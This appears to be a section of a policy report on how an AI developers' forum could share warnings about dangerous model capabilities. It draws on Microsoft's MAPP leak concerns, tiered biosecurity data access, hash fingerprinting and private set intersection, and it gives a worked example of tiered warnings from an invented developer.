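Suppose a forum sends a report to *n* recipients, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. Each recipient keeps the secret with a probability of 0.99, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% |
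| 20 | 18.2% |
| 150 | 77.9% |

A group the size of the Aviation ISAC would therefore probably leak the report, even if each member had only a 1% chance of leaking it. To reduce the overall risk to 5.9% with 150 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking it would have to fall to 0.04%, about 25 times lower.

The risk also grows with each report. If the forum sent ten such reports to six recipients, the chance that at least one report leaked would be about 45%.

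The 1% is an assumption, and the recipients' risks are unlikely to be independent. If all the recipients read reports through one website, a single break-in could expose every report. If a 1% chance of such a break-in were the only danger, the total risk would be 1% whether the forum had six members or 150. For a given risk per recipient, shared causes like this make the formula overstate the chance of a leak. But the 1% may be too low for the most dangerous reports, because spies will try harder to steal them.

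Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If five recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and a sixth has a 10% chance, the chance of a leak is 10.4%. Removing the sixth reduces it to 0.5%. A forum may therefore gain more from finding the member most likely to leak than from limiting the number of recipients.

The forum should count readers as well as companies. If 30 employees at each of five companies read a report, it has 150 readers. This count is too crude to predict a leak, but it is a good reason to send the most dangerous details to very few people and to assume that anything widely read will eventually get out.

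### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has long faced this problem with software flaws. In 2008 it launched the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of flaws before Microsoft releases its regular fixes, so that they can update their products to block attacks. According to Microsoft, members get technical details and occasionally proof-of-concept tools, which demonstrate that an attack works. These tools help defenders test their filters but could also help an attacker exploit the flaw.

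The programme had a confirmed breach in 2012, when Microsoft removed a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for violating its non-disclosure agreement.

A more serious case may have occurred in 2025. In July, hackers around the world exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating whether the early warnings had leaked. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quoted Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro, who said members had received notices about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to create the attacks.

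The evidence of a leak is circumstantial. Childs noted that most of the attack traffic came from China, but that would also be true if Chinese hackers had found the flaws without help. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed a leak.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft had nonetheless limited access for members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code. They get "a more general written description" at the same time as the fix, according to Windows Central, which puts the number of Chinese members at about a dozen.

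Microsoft's current description of the programme includes these levels:

| Level | Notice before the monthly update | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General information | 6 hours | Possibly the level for members under mandatory disclosure laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Closed to companies under mandatory disclosure laws or policies |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | For experienced companies that protect customers effectively and share intelligence with Microsoft |

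If the six-hour level is indeed for the restricted members, they now get a short head start.

Microsoft's response was sensible because it gave the riskier members less information without expelling them. A non-disclosure agreement can't reliably protect information that a member's government can legally demand. But honest security companies in China now have less time to protect their customers, some of which may be hospitals or power companies.

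An AI forum that admits foreign developers will face the same choice. It should ask every applicant, including American ones, which laws could force the applicant to hand over a report. A developer with a broad duty to disclose could still receive urgent advice on safeguards, without the evidence behind it.

In an earlier description of its programme, Microsoft said it invited a small group of members to test its guidance on detecting attacks. The forum could similarly ask one member to try out a draft warning. If that member's engineers can't act on it, the sender has removed too much detail.

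### Access to sensitive biological data

Some researchers need the details that a warning leaves out. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their partners published a study of biosecurity screening in *Science* but withheld some of the data and code from the public version. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to that material.

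Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the rules for access. A researcher applies to IBBIS, stating who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. The material is in several tiers, ranging from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and, at the top, critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidence before they receive anything.

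Under the arrangement, IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can't continue. The EMR-ISAC depended on a sponsor's continued support, but this scheme does not, because Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work permanently.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes tiers of access based on risk, and CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans stricter checks on users who want higher-risk data or tools from its pandemic preparedness system.

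Tiered access suits research better than emergencies. A committee may need weeks to check an applicant, but a developer about to release a model needs an answer within days, so an AI forum should approve its experts in advance. An approved user could still break the agreement. Microsoft's account gives no figures on how many people have applied or how long decisions take.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to develop safety tools that are too sensitive to publish and share them with others in the field. It could use rules like these to decide who gets them, but it would need to make sure that the cost of applying did not exclude small developers. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) raised the same concern about poorly funded scientists.

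### Sharing fingerprints

Developers can sometimes compare dangerous material without sending it, by exchanging fingerprints of the files. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Identical files always produce identical fingerprints, and with a good method nobody can rebuild a long, unpredictable file from its fingerprint.

Suppose a developer finds 500 documents in its training data that contain dangerous instructions. It sends other developers the documents' fingerprints, but not the documents themselves. The other developers calculate fingerprints for their own training data and delete any document that matches.

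Fingerprint matching works only for exact copies, because changing one comma in a document produces a completely different fingerprint. Looser methods can match similar documents, but they generally reveal more about the content. Fingerprints are also no use for warning recipients about an ability they have never recorded.

A match creates an attention hazard because the recipient already has the document. An employee who looks up the match learns which of the recipient's billions of files an expert considered dangerous. The recipient should therefore have software delete matching documents automatically and restrict who can see the results.

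Predictable information needs more protection than fingerprinting provides. If OpenAI sent Anthropic the fingerprints of suspicious customers' email addresses, Anthropic could calculate the fingerprints of millions of known addresses and see which ones were on the list.

### Private matching

Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, reduces that problem by letting two companies find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

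In one common method, each company has a secret number. Suppose Companies A and B have the same email address on their lists, and a standard formula turns it into the number 4. A's secret number is 3 and B's is 5. They divide the result of each calculation by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. Company A raises 4 to the power of 3, which is 64. The remainder is 18, and it sends this to Company B.
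2. Company B raises 18 to the power of 5. The remainder is 3.
3. Company B also raises the original 4 to the power of 5. The remainder is 12, and it sends this to Company A.
4. Company A raises 12 to the power of 3. The remainder is again 3.

The results match because the order of the powers makes no difference. A different address, represented by 9, would give a final result of 6. Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither company can find the other's secret by trying every possibility.

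Two developers could use this to find accounts that both suspect of collecting dangerous answers or copying their models.

But a dishonest company could add guessed addresses to its list to find out whether the other company has them on its list. Limiting the size of the lists and checking where the entries came from would make this harder. Criminals can also avoid a match by using a different email address at each company. And a match proves only that both companies hold the same item, so someone still has to decide whether the customer is dangerous.

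### Letting an outsider run the test

A trusted third party, the role that MITRE plays for airlines, can do what matching can't, which is to examine a new finding.

A developer could give an outside evaluator the test that revealed a dangerous ability in its model. The evaluator would run the test on the other companies' models and tell each company its own result. The forum might learn only, for example, that three of five models had the same ability. The companies could then strengthen their safeguards without seeing the first model's answers.

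The test questions could still leak, because the companies' computers would normally record them. Each company would have to stop recording the questions or let the evaluator run the model on a separate, secure system. The evaluator would also become an attractive target for spies, since it would hold the industry's most dangerous findings.

The evaluator must be competent in both biology and AI, and free to ask the important questions and publish results that a paying developer dislikes. If it worked under limits like those that METR and Redwood Research accepted in the Hugging Face investigation, other developers could learn that a danger was real but not whether the proposed safeguard would stop it.

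### A worked warning

Northfield, an invented developer, recruits 60 volunteers with no training in biology and asks them to complete a harmless task that requires the same skills as one stage of a dangerous one. Half use Northfield's newest model, and half use only a search engine. Eighteen of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with six of the other 30. Northfield's experts conclude that the model would give a novice real help with the dangerous task.

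Northfield writes four versions of its findings.

**The public version** carries a CLEAR label. Northfield publishes it after strengthening its safeguards:

> In testing, we found that one of our models could give people without scientific training significant help with a dangerous biological task. We have strengthened its safeguards, and an independent evaluator repeated the test and found that the model no longer gave this help. We have informed the government and other developers. Customers do not need to do anything. Scientists whose legitimate work is affected can contact us to apply for access.

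**The all-member version** carries an AMBER+STRICT label and goes to the other companies in the forum within a day of the finding:

> Our newest model gave novices significant help with one stage of a dangerous biological task. In a trial using a harmless substitute, 18 of 30 people with the model succeeded, compared with 6 of 30 with a search engine. We consider the danger severe, but our confidence is moderate because we have run the trial only once. Other models with similar knowledge of biology may have the same problem. We ask you to test your models and safeguards within seven days, across all the restricted biology topics on the forum's standard list, and to tell the forum when you have finished. The evaluator can run our test on your model if you wish. You may use this notice only to improve safety, not to improve a model's abilities in biology.

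**The named-expert version** carries a RED label. It goes to one biosecurity specialist at each of the other five companies and to the evaluator, who have all passed checks in advance. Northfield would fill in the words in brackets:

> The model helped with (category of task) and was most useful at (general stage). Our safeguards missed this because of (type of weakness). The attached summary includes the volunteers' scores, the marking method and where our reviewers disagreed, but not the model's answers. You may tell your engineers which safeguards to change, but not which task prompted the change. You may examine further evidence at the evaluator's secure office.

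**The originator-only version** is a record that Northfield does not send to anyone:

> This file contains the full questions, the model's answers and the reviewers' technical notes. Keep it on a computer with no network connection. Two authorised employees must be present to open it. The evaluator may examine it here. Review in 12 months whether to keep or destroy it.

If 30 employees read the all-member version at each company, it might reach 150 people and, on the assumptions above, would have a 77.9% chance of leaking. Northfield should therefore write it so that a leak would do little damage. An attacker who read it would learn that some models may help with some biological task, but not which task or how to get the help. The named-expert version has only six recipients, so its chance of leaking is 5.9%.

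The public version has to wait for the safeguards, but the all-member version shouldn't. If Northfield had already let people download the model, it could not reliably add safeguards to every copy. It might then have to leave the model's name out of the public statement and concentrate on warning the authorities, who could help protect the public in other ways.

### Who decides what to remove

Northfield's employees may disagree about which details are dangerous. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that the reviewers of an earlier report on the work with Microsoft had widely varying opinions, largely because they differed in how much risk they would accept. The team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence.

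A forum that worked this way would send out warnings too vague to use. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models for biology, had an easier time. His company asked reviewers to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly quickly. That instruction probably helped them agree, but part of the reason may be that it excluded the more speculative dangers.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, proposes a more formal method. It scores the probability and the impact of misuse, each from one to five. The two scores place a piece of research in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers might publish low-risk work in full and leave the methods or data out of higher-risk work. An independent group checks the decisions.

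The paper has not been peer reviewed, and a score can make a guess look more precise than it is. But scoring the likelihood and severity of misuse separately would help reviewers find out which they disagree about. A forum could give a small panel one day to decide by majority vote, so that a single cautious member could not hold up a warning. Northfield should keep the right to withhold its most dangerous details, because a developer that loses control of them may not report at all.

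### How can anyone check the warning?

The other developers have to take much of Northfield's warning on trust. Northfield could be wrong, or could exaggerate a danger to make its rivals delay their products. If it withholds the evidence, the other developers may be unable to tell.

In 2013, researchers at California's public health department reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed existing antitoxins could not stop it. The journal made an exception to its usual rules to allow the omission.

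Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin later blocked the toxin in mice and in cells with an existing antitoxin, according to a June 2015 report by CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota. The CDC's Susan Maslanka suggested that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin, but said this was a guess.

The alarm had lasted for about 20 months after publication. NPR (2014) reported that the CDC had asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014. A scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute told NPR that earlier access would have given researchers "a jump on things". The California department later said that the situation had been unusual and posed no immediate threat, and that it had chosen to proceed carefully.

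The case is a strong argument against giving the originator sole control of the evidence, but a weaker one for publishing everything. Qualified researchers corrected the mistake after receiving the strain under federal controls, so the correction didn't require making the strain available to everyone.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US government's biosecurity advisory board, praised the journal for warning of the danger while withholding the details, according to CIDRAP. But he thought that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner and that researchers could have shared the sequence under confidential agreements. He suggested that a third party with no conflict of interest could manage such data, or that a rule could require its release after a set time.

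Both suggestions would work for an AI forum, with some changes. An evaluator could examine Northfield's full record, repeat part of the trial with new volunteers, and tell members whether the result held up without describing the answers. This would catch most honest mistakes, though an evaluator using the same test could miss the same problems Northfield did.

Members could also check the finding by repeating Northfield's trial on their own models with a harmless substitute task. Sofroniew told the workshop that his company uses peaceful substitutes to demonstrate what its models can do. However, success on a substitute may not carry over to the dangerous task. Diggans pointed out that researchers can't simply make suspicious proteins to see whether they would be good weapons, so some uncertainty will remain even among experts with full access.

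If Northfield gave the forum a fingerprint of its sealed record on the day of the warning, an investigator could later confirm that nobody had altered the file. This would not prove that the finding was true, but it would keep Northfield from improving its evidence unnoticed after a dispute began.

An automatic release date is riskier for AI than Keim's proposal might suggest, because instructions for a biological weapon may remain useful for decades. The forum should instead require a review after a year, when Northfield should have to justify any continued secrecy to the evaluator.

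How much proof members need also depends on what Northfield asks them to do. They should spend a week testing a model even if they have doubts, because missing a real danger would be worse than losing the week. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is far more disruptive. Before a company does that because of another developer's warning, its own expert or the evaluator should have seen the evidence, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
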